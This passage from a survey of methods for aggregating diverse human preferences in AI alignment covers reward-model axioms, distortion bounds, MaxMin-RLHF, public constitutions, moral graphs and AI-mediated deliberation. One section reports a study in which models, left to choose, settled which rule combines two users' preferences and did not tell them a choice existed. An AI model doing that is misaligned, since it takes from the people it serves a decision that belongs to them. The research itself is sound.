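- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the rule must return it.

Bradley-Terry training, like training with any of a broad class of similar loss functions, can fail both. The proof uses six responses in three pairs of near-duplicates. Everyone prefers the same member of one pair, but the fitted model ranks the other member higher because fitting the big disagreements elsewhere reduces the total error more. This happens even though the model is trained on every person's complete ranking and a weighted sum of the features could reproduce any one of those rankings exactly.

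According to Halpern and colleagues, later work extended the unanimity failure to more flexible reward models. These proofs show that failures can happen but don't establish how often they do. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than the linear Bradley-Terry model on data that includes real preferences.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that always satisfies both. It fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those the reward model can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference.

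Pareto optimality is hard to dispute, but a developer could reasonably reject the majority axiom. In the care-home case, the majority ranking is A, B, C, the same as Group 1's. Any rule that satisfies the axiom must return this ranking if the reward model can produce it, however much Group 2 dislikes A. Someone who wants a compromise won't count Borda's failure to satisfy the axiom here as a fault.

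### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of what pooled comparisons miss. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, American aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, and a few lose information they need to afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which response has the highest average utility.

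Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can get. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a training method delivers. A distortion of 2 means the method may deliver only half the achievable average utility. For comparison, choosing B instead of A in the care-home case gives a ratio of 0.64/0.58, or about 1.10.

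They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1, that the number of people is unlimited and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A number β, the same for everyone, sets how reliably people pick the response they prefer. If each person gives one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

A rule called maximal lotteries achieves this limit. It chooses probabilities for the responses so that no other mixture of responses would beat the chosen one more often than it loses to it. In the three-group circle above, it gives each response a probability of one third. With the original two groups, it picks A every time, so unlike a proportional lottery, it can give a minority's preferred response no chance of being chosen. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model toward this solution by having it compete against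 alternative versions of itself.

For Borda, and so for ordinary reward models without limits on how far training can go, Gölz and colleagues proved an upper bound equal to the square of the formula:

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Maximal lotteries | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

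Reliable choices make the guarantee worse because a person who always picks the response they like better, however slightly, reveals nothing about how much better they like it. The proof of the limit uses this fact. With β at 5, suppose about 2.5% of people value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so no rule can pick out that response, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

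In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original one. With this restriction, Gölz and colleagues found that the worst-case distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. The same is true of DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis, but Nash learning keeps its guarantee. Their exponential example requires most comparisons to include a response that the model will hardly ever produce. They leave open what happens when the compared responses are typical of the original model. Their worst-case results also don't measure how much a typical model loses.

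A single comparison from each person can't distinguish a population where everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of preferences if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. This is another reason to record which choices came from the same rater.

A method can do well on average and still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extended the optimal bound on distortion to every listed group at once, for models that are given a user's group memberships and can vary their answers accordingly. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, its method gave the worst-served group an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The guarantee is weaker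 for small groups, which supply fewer comparisons.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the max-min rule to fine-tuning. They first proved that a model trained on a single reward must fall short of what a group could get from a model of its own. The minimum shortfall is proportional to

d × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the population and d measures how much its preferences stand out from those of the other groups. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry choices and scores that are weighted sums of features. Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but when groups want different things, any model they share will disappoint at least one of them, including a model trained by max-min.

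The method has two stages. The first sorts raters into groups without labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters, and repeats the assignment and retraining. The second stage fine-tunes the language model. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and trains toward that group's preferences.

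In the larger experiments, GPT-4 acted as the raters. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 70% of one group's choices correctly. When the other group was ten times larger, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. For one pair of groups, the max-min model's responses beat the original model's 58% of the time by the majority's standards and 56% by the minority's. For a single-reward model trained on ten-to-one data, the figures were 56% and 45%.

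Balancing the data worked almost as well. The single-reward model scored 56% and 53% when both groups supplied equal numbers of raters, and with only 50 test prompts, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short ones, but a single review can satisfy both. *MPO* (2025) adds that the method is unstable and takes a lot of compute to train.

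Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a cautious rule that doesn't require sorting raters into groups. Their reward model predicts a spread of possible scores for each response, and the developer judges the response by the low end of that spread, which penalises responses that divide raters. They tested the rule on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and the best cautious version did so 13% of the time. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

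### Comparing strengths of conviction

Mean welfare requires measuring both groups' utilities in the same unit. If all of Group 2's utilities were 20% higher, B would beat A by 0.66 to 0.65. Max-min also requires a common zero point. Adding 0.3 to all of Group 2's utilities would change the max-min choice from B to A, because Group 1 would be worse off under B than Group 2 would be under A.

Pairwise comparisons don't determine where a reward scale's zero lies, because adding the same amount to every score in a Bradley-Terry model leaves all its predictions unchanged. A developer who trains a separate reward model for each group and then helps the group with the lowest reward therefore has to choose the zero of each scale.

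A simple convention is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst response gets 0 and their best gets 1. In the care-home case, A then leads narrowly on average, 0.60 to 0.58. But this gives someone who finds the question trivial the same influence as someone whose family it could break apart. Response times may carry some information about strength of preference, as Halpern and colleagues note, but a quick answer could also come from a careless rater.

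Whether strength should count depends on what it measures. A parent's larger stake can justify extra weight, as it did for seats on the panel, but the intensity of a moral conviction should not. Someone who is certain that C is correct may just be more dogmatic than a neighbour who has thought about it longer, and a rule that rewards certainty gives dogmatic people extra weight. Developers should therefore ask separately how an answer would affect a person's life and how sure that person is that it is right, and set weights using only the effect on the person's life.

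### Rights that a vote can't remove

Maximizing mean welfare can justify serious harm to a few people. If a response raises welfare by 0.05 for each of 95% of people and lowers it by 0.9 for each of the other 5%, the average still rises slightly. Max-min would usually block such a response, but it can also let any group veto something harmless that the group strongly dislikes.

The alternative is to exempt some matters from the vote. A developer could decide that the care-home model will never help a user move a competent parent against her will, whatever the raters prefer. This seems right for serious harms, since rights exist to protect people who would lose the vote. As with Kazeev and Phan's floor, someone has to defend the choice of which matters are exempt. Rights can also conflict with what everyone prefers. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that if two people each have the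 final say over one private matter, respecting both rights can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative.

Exemptions can also affect the choice among the responses that remain. Suppose the developer decides that C violates the user's right to run their own life. Borda picks A if the developer removes C before collecting comparisons, but B still wins if the developer removes C after the count. Developers who use Borda should decide which responses are permissible before they see any results, and say whether raters will still compare the forbidden ones.

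### Strategic answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that, because of the link with Borda, raters who know the rule may have a reason to lie. If a little over a third of Group 1 pretended to prefer C to B, B would drop below A and Group 1 would get its favourite. Group 2 could retaliate by pretending that C was its own first choice. If everyone in both groups lied in these ways, C would win with 1.4 points, although everyone prefers B to C.

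Lying can change the max-min choice too. If group 1 claimed that B is worth nothing to it, A would become the max-min choice. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that doesn't use chance and has at least three possible winners sometimes rewards lying, unless one person decides everything. The proportional lottery avoids the problem because your answer has an effect only if the lottery picks you, and then you get whatever you named.

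Paid raters who see a few random pairs probably have little opportunity or reason to manipulate the result. The risk is greater in an open call, where an organised group can tell its members how to answer. Keeping the rule secret would make manipulation harder, but it would also stop participants from checking how the developer used their judgements.

### Who may choose the rule

Once the rankings are known, choosing a rule means choosing the outcome, because Borda selects B and majority comparison selects A. A developer who trains an ordinary reward model makes this choice by default, and a model that advises several people at once may do the same.

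*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) gave three models the ratings of two users who had to agree on one of five options. In the main cases, one option had the highest total rating and another had the highest minimum rating, so mean welfare and max-min gave different results. When the prompt didn't mention who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models recommended a single option 93–98% of the time. When the users kept that decision for themselves, the models almost never recommended a single option. They explained what each approach would recommend and asked which the users wanted.

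All three models could apply either rule perfectly on request. When users let the models choose, every model always gave a recommendation, but the models differed in how often their recommendations matched each rule. So two siblings who ask a model to settle what to do about their mother may get an answer that depends on which model they asked, without learning that there was a choice of rule.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that the public should decide such questions democratically, including how much weight each stakeholder group gets. It suggests a deliberative council with expert advisers. The council would need its own voting rule, so the regress that Gabriel described would remain, but a company with an interest in the result would no longer make the decision.

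Whoever decides should fix the rule before seeing the judgements, when nobody yet knows which answer it will produce. The developer can then run several other rules on the same data and publish the results. In the care-home case, this would show that C loses under every rule, and that the choice between A and B depends on how much protection a minority should get from an answer it dislikes.

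## Seeking agreement through deliberation before training

Deliberation lets people hear reasons, change their minds and propose principles that nobody had offered them, whereas voting rules count the judgements people already hold. A member of Group 2 who ranked Response C first might still accept "ask what the parent wants before giving advice", and so might most of Group 1. If both groups endorse that principle, the developer can train the model on it and has less to settle by a vote.

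### From public statements to a constitution

In Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, researchers from Anthropic and an organisation called the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write a constitution, then trained a model on it. They used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on everyone else's. The process had six steps:

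1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. The researchers wrote 21 example statements to start the process, basing seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
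3. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a model the ability to report anything.
4. Software sorted the participants into opinion groups, and the researchers scored each statement by how widely all the groups agreed with it.
5. They kept the highest-scoring statements, merged those that overlapped and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."
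6. They fine-tuned a model with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares pairs of responses against the constitution's principles. Its choices serve as preference data about harmlessness, while human raters still supply the preference data about helpfulness.

The opinion groups in step 4 don't depend on age, faith or party. Polis places people with similar voting records near one another on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into clusters. In this case it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The score for a statement s, called group-aware consensus, multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

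GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s)

Here P(agree | g, s) is the estimated chance that a random member of group g agrees with the statement. The researchers' cut-off worked out at 0.723. Some invented figures show what passes if the two care-home groups are also the two opinion groups:

| Statement | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should respect families | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Yes |
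| The AI should ask what the parent wants | 90% | 82% | 0.74 | Yes |
| The AI should leave the choice to the user | 95% | 35% | 0.33 | No |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to object that this process is a kind of majority rule. The statement in the last row would win an ordinary vote, since 71% of all participants agree with it, but Group 2's opposition keeps it out. The score gives much less protection to a minority that doesn't form its own cluster. If members of a small faith make up 5% of each cluster, they can all reject a statement that everyone else accepts, and it will still score 0.90.

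### What the public constitution changed

The researchers trained a second model on Anthropic's published constitution and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it described behaviour to encourage more often than behaviour to avoid.

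*Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public model showed less social bias than the standard model in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability and age. The two models scored almost identically on general knowledge and school mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. Raters slightly favoured the standard model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

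The public model was also more willing to answer some questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence at length, while the standard model refused. But it seems to have refused more often on political opinions. Its answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans' views than the standard model's, across the political spectrum. This would be a failure in a model meant to simulate survey responses, but it may be what the participants asked for in an impartial adviser.

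These tests don't establish that the model follows its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025), a later work on crafting constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle. The lower bias is encouraging, but it could also be an accidental effect of the wording.

### What the researchers decided themselves

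The public supplied most of the ideas, but the researchers made several choices that affected the result. They chose the country, the screening questions and the example statements, and decided which submissions were irrelevant. They also counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and set the cut-off to admit the same number from the public. This kept the two models comparable, but the number of ideas in a company document then determined how much agreement a public principle needed.

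The score also depends on the number of opinion groups, because each group adds another factor. A statement with 90% support in every group passes with a score of 0.81 if there are two groups, but fails with 0.66 if there are four.

Huang and colleagues list most of these decisions and tried to limit their own influence, for example by having three people merge statements independently before comparing results. They gave every principle that passed equal weight, even though participants probably cared about some much more than others. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is a large omission for anyone interested in moral disagreement. If one principle favours the user's freedom and another favours care for the elderly, the constitution has no rule for which should prevail on the care-home question.

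### Communities that write their own constitutions

The Collective Intelligence Project later built a web tool, described in its post *Community Models*, that lets any group write a constitution for an open model. Its *Community Model Library* includes groups such as people returning from long prison terms, AI and Faith (whose leader attended Anthropic's meetings), and a community that wanted a model aligned to quotations from the film director Werner Herzog.

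A community can ask for things that would never pass a national vote. Under the former prisoners' entry in an earlier version of the library, the model should always recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. This advice is useful to former prisoners, but most Americans would have no reason to think of it. AI and Faith wanted a model that draws on many belief systems without ranking them, so the group still has to deal with disagreement among its own members. Writing a separate constitution for each community reduces the conflicts a developer has to settle but doesn't eliminate them.

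### The moral graph

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that received one of OpenAI's grants for democratic input, thinks statements are the wrong thing to collect. Its paper *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) says that winning statements on Polis are often vague, and cites "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" from the public constitution as an example.

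The institute instead collects values, defining each as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and sees as part of living well, not just as a means to something else. A chatbot interviews each participant about how a model should respond to a difficult request. Suppose a member of Group 2 starts with "children owe their parents a home." The chatbot would ask about a time when she acted on this and what she paid attention to. The resulting "values card" might list signs that a parent feels they are a burden, and chances to return the care she received as a child.

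Participants then judge pairs of cards. For each pair, a language model writes a short story about someone who used to follow one value in a certain context and now follows the other, and participants say whether that person became wiser. Value X counts as wiser than value Y in a context if someone who has learned to choose by X no longer needs Y, because X clarifies what mattered about Y or balances it with other concerns. If most participants judge X wiser, the graph gets an arrow from Y to X for that context.

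To find the best value in each context, the institute uses PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that is itself highly ranked. If Alice judges Betty's value wiser than her own, and Betty judges Carla's wiser than hers, Alice's judgement also raises the rank of Carla's value.

The institute tried this with 500 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex and politics. Each participant discussed one of three requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion and one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework. The process took about 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants saw their own card beside one that others thought wiser and one that others thought less wise, and 89% said its position was fair. In its first report, *OpenAI x DFT*, the institute says that Republicans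 and Democrats often started from different values and then agreed that a third was wiser than either.

Participants thought it wiser to help users think critically about different viewpoints than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints, so lists may be a poor way to achieve Overton pluralism. People with relevant experience also seemed to gain influence. "Informed Autonomy", the value that women who had considered an abortion mentioned most often, rose toward the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes.

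The main weakness is that the language model wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. The paper acknowledges this risk of model bias. A good check would be to show half the participants a story in which the same person moves in the opposite direction, and keep an arrow only if both halves favour the same value.

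### Whether anyone trained a model on the graph

Under the institute's plan for fine-tuning, a model would identify the moral context of each user message and look up the highest-ranked card for that context. People or another model would then rate how well several candidate responses follow that card, and the developer would train on the ratings. Alternatively, a model could write one response for each card, and the cards' order in the graph would supply the preference data.

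The 2024 paper only proposes this. It says the institute was fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph, and Klingefjord's grant page in *Wise AI* describes a plan to generate synthetic data for the fine-tuning. That year the institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a model it trained with finished answers and DPO. But the model's documentation describes artificial conversations, with values that a language model identified, and doesn't mention the 500 participants or their graph. The participants therefore approved only of the process. The institute expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

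### Letting a machine draft the agreement

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier attempt at DeepMind to help small groups agree on a text. People in Britain wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits, and a language model wrote 16 candidate statements for each group. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each candidate, based on that member's written opinion, and the system chose the statement with the highest predicted average.

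On questions that had divided a group, everyone at least somewhat agreed with one of the model's statements 40.8% of the time. That is impressive, but most divided groups still didn't reach unanimity. When the researchers secretly left out some people's opinions, those people rated their agreement with the resulting statements about half a point lower on a seven-point scale, so the model was responding to what particular people had written and not just producing pleasant prose.

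Its successor was the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It replaced the predicted average with a simulated election, in which a reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidate statements and a voting rule picks the winner. Participants then criticised the winning statement, and the machine revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and groups ended up less divided than they began.

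Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, add that the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minority views more weight than their share. This is an advantage over a plain vote. But the participants never spoke to one another, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the process a very controlled form of deliberation. Both DeepMind projects also trained a mediator rather than an assistant that gives moral advice.

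### AI agents that deliberate for people

All these processes take people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that although an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. A developer with hundreds of moral questions can't expect the same people to deliberate on all of them.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of the deliberation for people. Each of 746 Americans took part in three processes, in random order, to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data.

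- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people.
- With a representative, an agent interviewed the participant and then debated on their behalf.
- In the baseline, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

On average, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representatives and 6.1 for the baseline. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the baseline and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Representatives were clearly better than the baseline on every measure, but how close they came to direct discussion depends on what participants were asked. The 68% matches the questionnaire they filled in after each process. The same calculation gives about 58% when they compared the three processes directly,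 and 40% for ratings they gave during the discussions.

In the "direct discussion", participants also talked to machines. Participants split evenly when asked to compare representatives with a discussion among humans, which they hadn't experienced in the study.

The more serious problem is unequal influence. In 5,947 simulated debates, the researchers varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each represented person wanted. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their demands in numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those running on Mistral Large the least. In the human study, people with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, compared with direct discussion. People therefore have two reasons to ask for a stubborn agent, and if everyone does, the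 deliberation turns into hard bargaining. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets as one remedy but haven't tested them.

An agent may also change its position when the person it represents wouldn't. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports the opposite error in a small study of 20 people discussing the ethics of AI in hiring. People with and without experience of job-hunting moved much closer together, but most versions of the simulated discussion reproduced only about a third of this movement. Agents can apparently agree too easily or too little depending on the task, so developers should ask the people being represented to check a sample of the agreements.

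### Whether agreement lasts

Most of this evidence was collected during the session or immediately afterwards. For example, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that the most extreme opinions in each group moved closer together during discussion, most of all when an AI had first helped participants reflect. The study measured these opinions as soon as the discussion ended. Tessler and colleagues say it remains an open question whether people need the trust built in face-to-face meetings to keep accepting an agreement.

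Studies of AI persuasion suggest that agreement reached through deliberation may fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the change in people's opinions remained a month after a conversation with a model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an average shift of 12.9 percentage points had shrunk to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again months later. Changes from deliberation may last better, since participants work out a position with others instead of hearing one side's case. If they don't, a model trained on the agreement would keep following it after the participants had gone back to their old views.

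Deliberation doesn't always produce agreement. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined three large deliberative events and found that disagreement grew on some issues, including 9% of the questions at one event. Developers could ask the same participants again after a few months and train only on principles they still endorse. This would delay training but cost little compared with recruiting a new sample.

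### Principles that everyone reads in their own way

Nearly everyone in both care-home groups would probably support the statement "Choose the response that is most respectful", but Group 1 would take it to mean respect for the user's choice and Group 2 respect for the parent. Training would then give the model one of these readings or a mix of the two, without anyone having voted on which. In the table of invented scores above, the statement that resolves the least disagreement also gets the highest score.

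Before their human study, Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 debates in which agents representing simulated people wrote open-ended policies on how to govern groups of AI agents. Every debate ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the text. Disagreement appeared only when the researchers switched to a fixed budget, where more money for one priority meant less for another. Real people might have been harder to please, but the contrast is good evidence that agreement on wording can conceal disagreement about what to do.

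Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from thousands of people could lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance."

Values cards are more specific, and the graph attaches each one to a context. But they record what a model should consider rather than what it should conclude, so both groups could approve a card about noticing whether a parent feels like a burden and still disagree about whether the move is wrong. The interview also treats a position such as "Abortion is murder" as a slogan with a more personal value beneath it. Participants generally felt that their cards expressed what they cared about, even when their opening remarks were ideological. Still, someone who considers abortion murder may think that claim is the most important thing to tell the model, and the card will leave it out.

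Before training begins, a developer can test a principle by having members of each group apply it to new cases. If Group 1 picks Response A as "most respectful" and Group 2 picks Response C, the principle needs rewriting because its wording hides their disagreement. Huang and colleagues suggest related improvements, such as showing participants examples of model behaviour and letting them discuss their statements.

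### People who never agree

Some members of Group 2 reject any compromise over the duty to parents. Reasons and better wording may not persuade them, and each method deals with such people differently.

Group-aware consensus leaves out any principle that a large enough group opposes, but the model must still answer questions about care homes. Where the constitution doesn't cover them, the model will fall back on its other training. If that training favours individual choice, as Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 21 models suggests it might, Group 2 loses even though it blocked Group 1's principle.

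The moral graph also omits conflicts that no third value resolves, which the institute says arose about 4% of the time. In those cases the model has discretion, or the developer can hold a vote or build separate models. In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the institute says its process shouldn't decide questions where one side must win and the other lose. The 4% figure is therefore partly a result of the design, which steers participants away from such questions.

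A machine-written statement could be attributed to a whole group even though some members reject it. Bakker and colleagues warn that someone could present a consensus as unanimous and misrepresent the minority. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from a critic named Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. On his reading, Habermas never said that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus, so people who still disagree after hearing every argument haven't failed at deliberating.

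Scaling up deliberation could remove all trace of minority views. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and then combining the tables' statements in stages. One benefit is that participants could inspect the statements at every stage. But if one person in ten holds a view and every table has one such person, all 100 statements could omit it, and nothing passed to the next stage would show that 100 people held it.

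Developers can prevent this by recording the objections to each statement, along with the number of people who share them, and passing both on to the people who write the training examples. Those writers would then know that a principle had, say, 88% support and what the other 12% found wrong with it. The model could learn to describe that objection accurately to users, even if the developer decides not to act on it.

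## Writing and checking the training examples

Someone has to write examples that show a model how to apply a principle such as "ask what the parent wants", or a finding such as 60% of people preferring Response A. Each example pairs a question that a user might ask with a response that puts the principle or judgement into practice. A developer can pay people to write a few examples by hand or have a language model write hundreds of thousands. Either way, the examples will contain facts, reasons and a tone that no stakeholder supplied, so someone needs to check them before training begins.

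### Eighty answers written by hand

OpenAI's PALMS is the best-known early example of the first approach. In 2021, two researchers, Solaiman and Dennison, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, set out a procedure with seven steps:

1. Choose the topics. They picked eight, including health, relationships, political opinion and terrorism.
2. Describe how the model should behave on each topic. On health, for example, it should not diagnose illnesses or prescribe treatment.
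3. Write the questions. Of their 80 questions, 70 covered broad subjects such as history and science, and 10 targeted topics where the model had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?"
4. Write the answers. They hired a professional writer, who worked from outlines on the 10 targeted questions. The answers ran from 40 to 340 words.
5. Fine-tune the model on the 80 pairs.
6. Test it on new questions.
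7. Add or change examples where the results are weak, and repeat. They did this once.

The quality of the written examples affected the model's output. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself, and the trained model's answers were as poor as hers.

Solaiman and Dennison applied the procedure to versions of GPT-3 with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For comparison, they trained control models on 100 neutral passages from books and Wikipedia. Three raters, who didn't know which model had written an answer, scored from 1 to 5 how well it matched the intended position. The trained models scored higher than both the originals and the controls, and the benefit grew with model size. The largest model's average scores were:

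| Topic | Original model | After PALMS |
|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics, such as beauty | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse and violence | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

This is a large effect for 80 examples, and the model wasn't only repeating them, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the examples brought out what GPT-3 had already learned from similar text. They infer that the same method could teach a model nearly any position. The training did little harm to the model's other abilities. On most of 18 tests of arithmetic, language and trivia, its scores stayed within about one percentage point of the original model's. The largest drop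 was about two points, in adding six-digit numbers.

The control was weak because its passages weren't questions and answers. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer questions at all, which GPT-3 did poorly before fine-tuning. A better control would use the question-and-answer format to argue for the opposite positions, which Solaiman and Dennison mention as future work.

Training also introduced new biases. The researchers had each model complete phrases such as "People would describe her as" and recorded the most common descriptive word. Slurs and insults became rarer, but the top word was "Tomboy" for women in one trained model, "Intelligence" for Jewish people in another, and "Heterosexual" for Muslims in the largest. Some smaller trained models still associated Muslims with terrorism. Even typical answers could contain harmful advice. When a test question described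 a teacher molesting a pupil, the largest trained model identified the abuse and suggested telling the police, but it also told the child to be grateful for having a choice.

### Whose positions the model learned

Solaiman and Dennison wrote the positions themselves, drawing on American law and international human rights law because they felt able to model that perspective. They don't present the positions as universal. The raters judged whether answers matched the positions, not whether the positions were right. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can teach a model chosen values with a small dataset, but it doesn't show whether the people affected would have chosen those values.

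Their position on relationships shows how much this matters. Under it, the model should support whatever standards the people in a relationship agree on, and treat those standards as depending on culture and personal needs. Telling a model to treat a moral question as subjective takes a side against everyone who thinks it isn't. On the care-home question, Group 1 could easily accept this position, but many members of Group 2 would object that a duty to parents doesn't depend on what a family agrees on.

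Later projects changed who supplies the values. Collective Constitutional AI took its principles from a public vote, and Zhang and colleagues collected judgements from raters in five countries. Developers also started using language models to write the examples, which let them cover far more people and questions than one hired writer could.

### Half a million examples from a survey

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) combined the two changes. They had language models turn people's answers to the Integrated Values Survey into preference examples for 20 countries. Interviewers for the survey had questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries, mostly face to face. The researchers kept 41 of the survey's 59 groups of questions, those about how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal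 practices, such as attending worship. They then sampled 100 people from each country to match its population by sex, age and education.

For each person and each group of questions, the process had two stages:

1. A model received the person's demographic details, the survey questions and the person's answers. It wrote five situations in which a user might ask for advice, each with one short response that fitted the answers and one that went against them. Its instructions were to take sides and not try to sound neutral.
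2. A model expanded each short response into a longer and more convincing one with the same position.

Agarwal and colleagues put the total at about 500,000 examples, although five for each of 41 question groups and 2,000 people comes to 410,000.

The training examples preserved some of the differences between countries. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a person came from 89.4% of the time using their survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the examples written for them, compared with 20% for random guessing. The spread of views within each country also stayed close to that in the survey answers.

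The researchers then used DPO to train separate versions of a small Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas, such as whether to give staff equal bonuses or reward performance. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared the averages with each country's scores in GLOBE, an older study of middle managers. The average error was 15.7% lower than the original model's for Japan and 27.7% lower for India (0.94 points instead of 1.30), with the other countries in between.

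The survey answers themselves seem to have helped. With 5,000 examples each, data written from Indian survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, and data written from invented Indian personas reduced it by 7.0%. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%. But the differences between the trained models were only about 18% as large as the differences between the countries' real scores. Training on the preferred responses as finished answers raised this to as much as 30%.

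### What the blind test measured

In a blind test, 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of responses and chose the one more typical of values commonly held in their country. 104 of them compared the PLURAL model with the original model. The chance that they chose the PLURAL model was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result wasn't statistically significant. The other 72 compared the PLURAL model with a model trained on Community Alignment. The chance that they chose the PLURAL model was 62% in India and 52% in Brazil, which is close to an even split.

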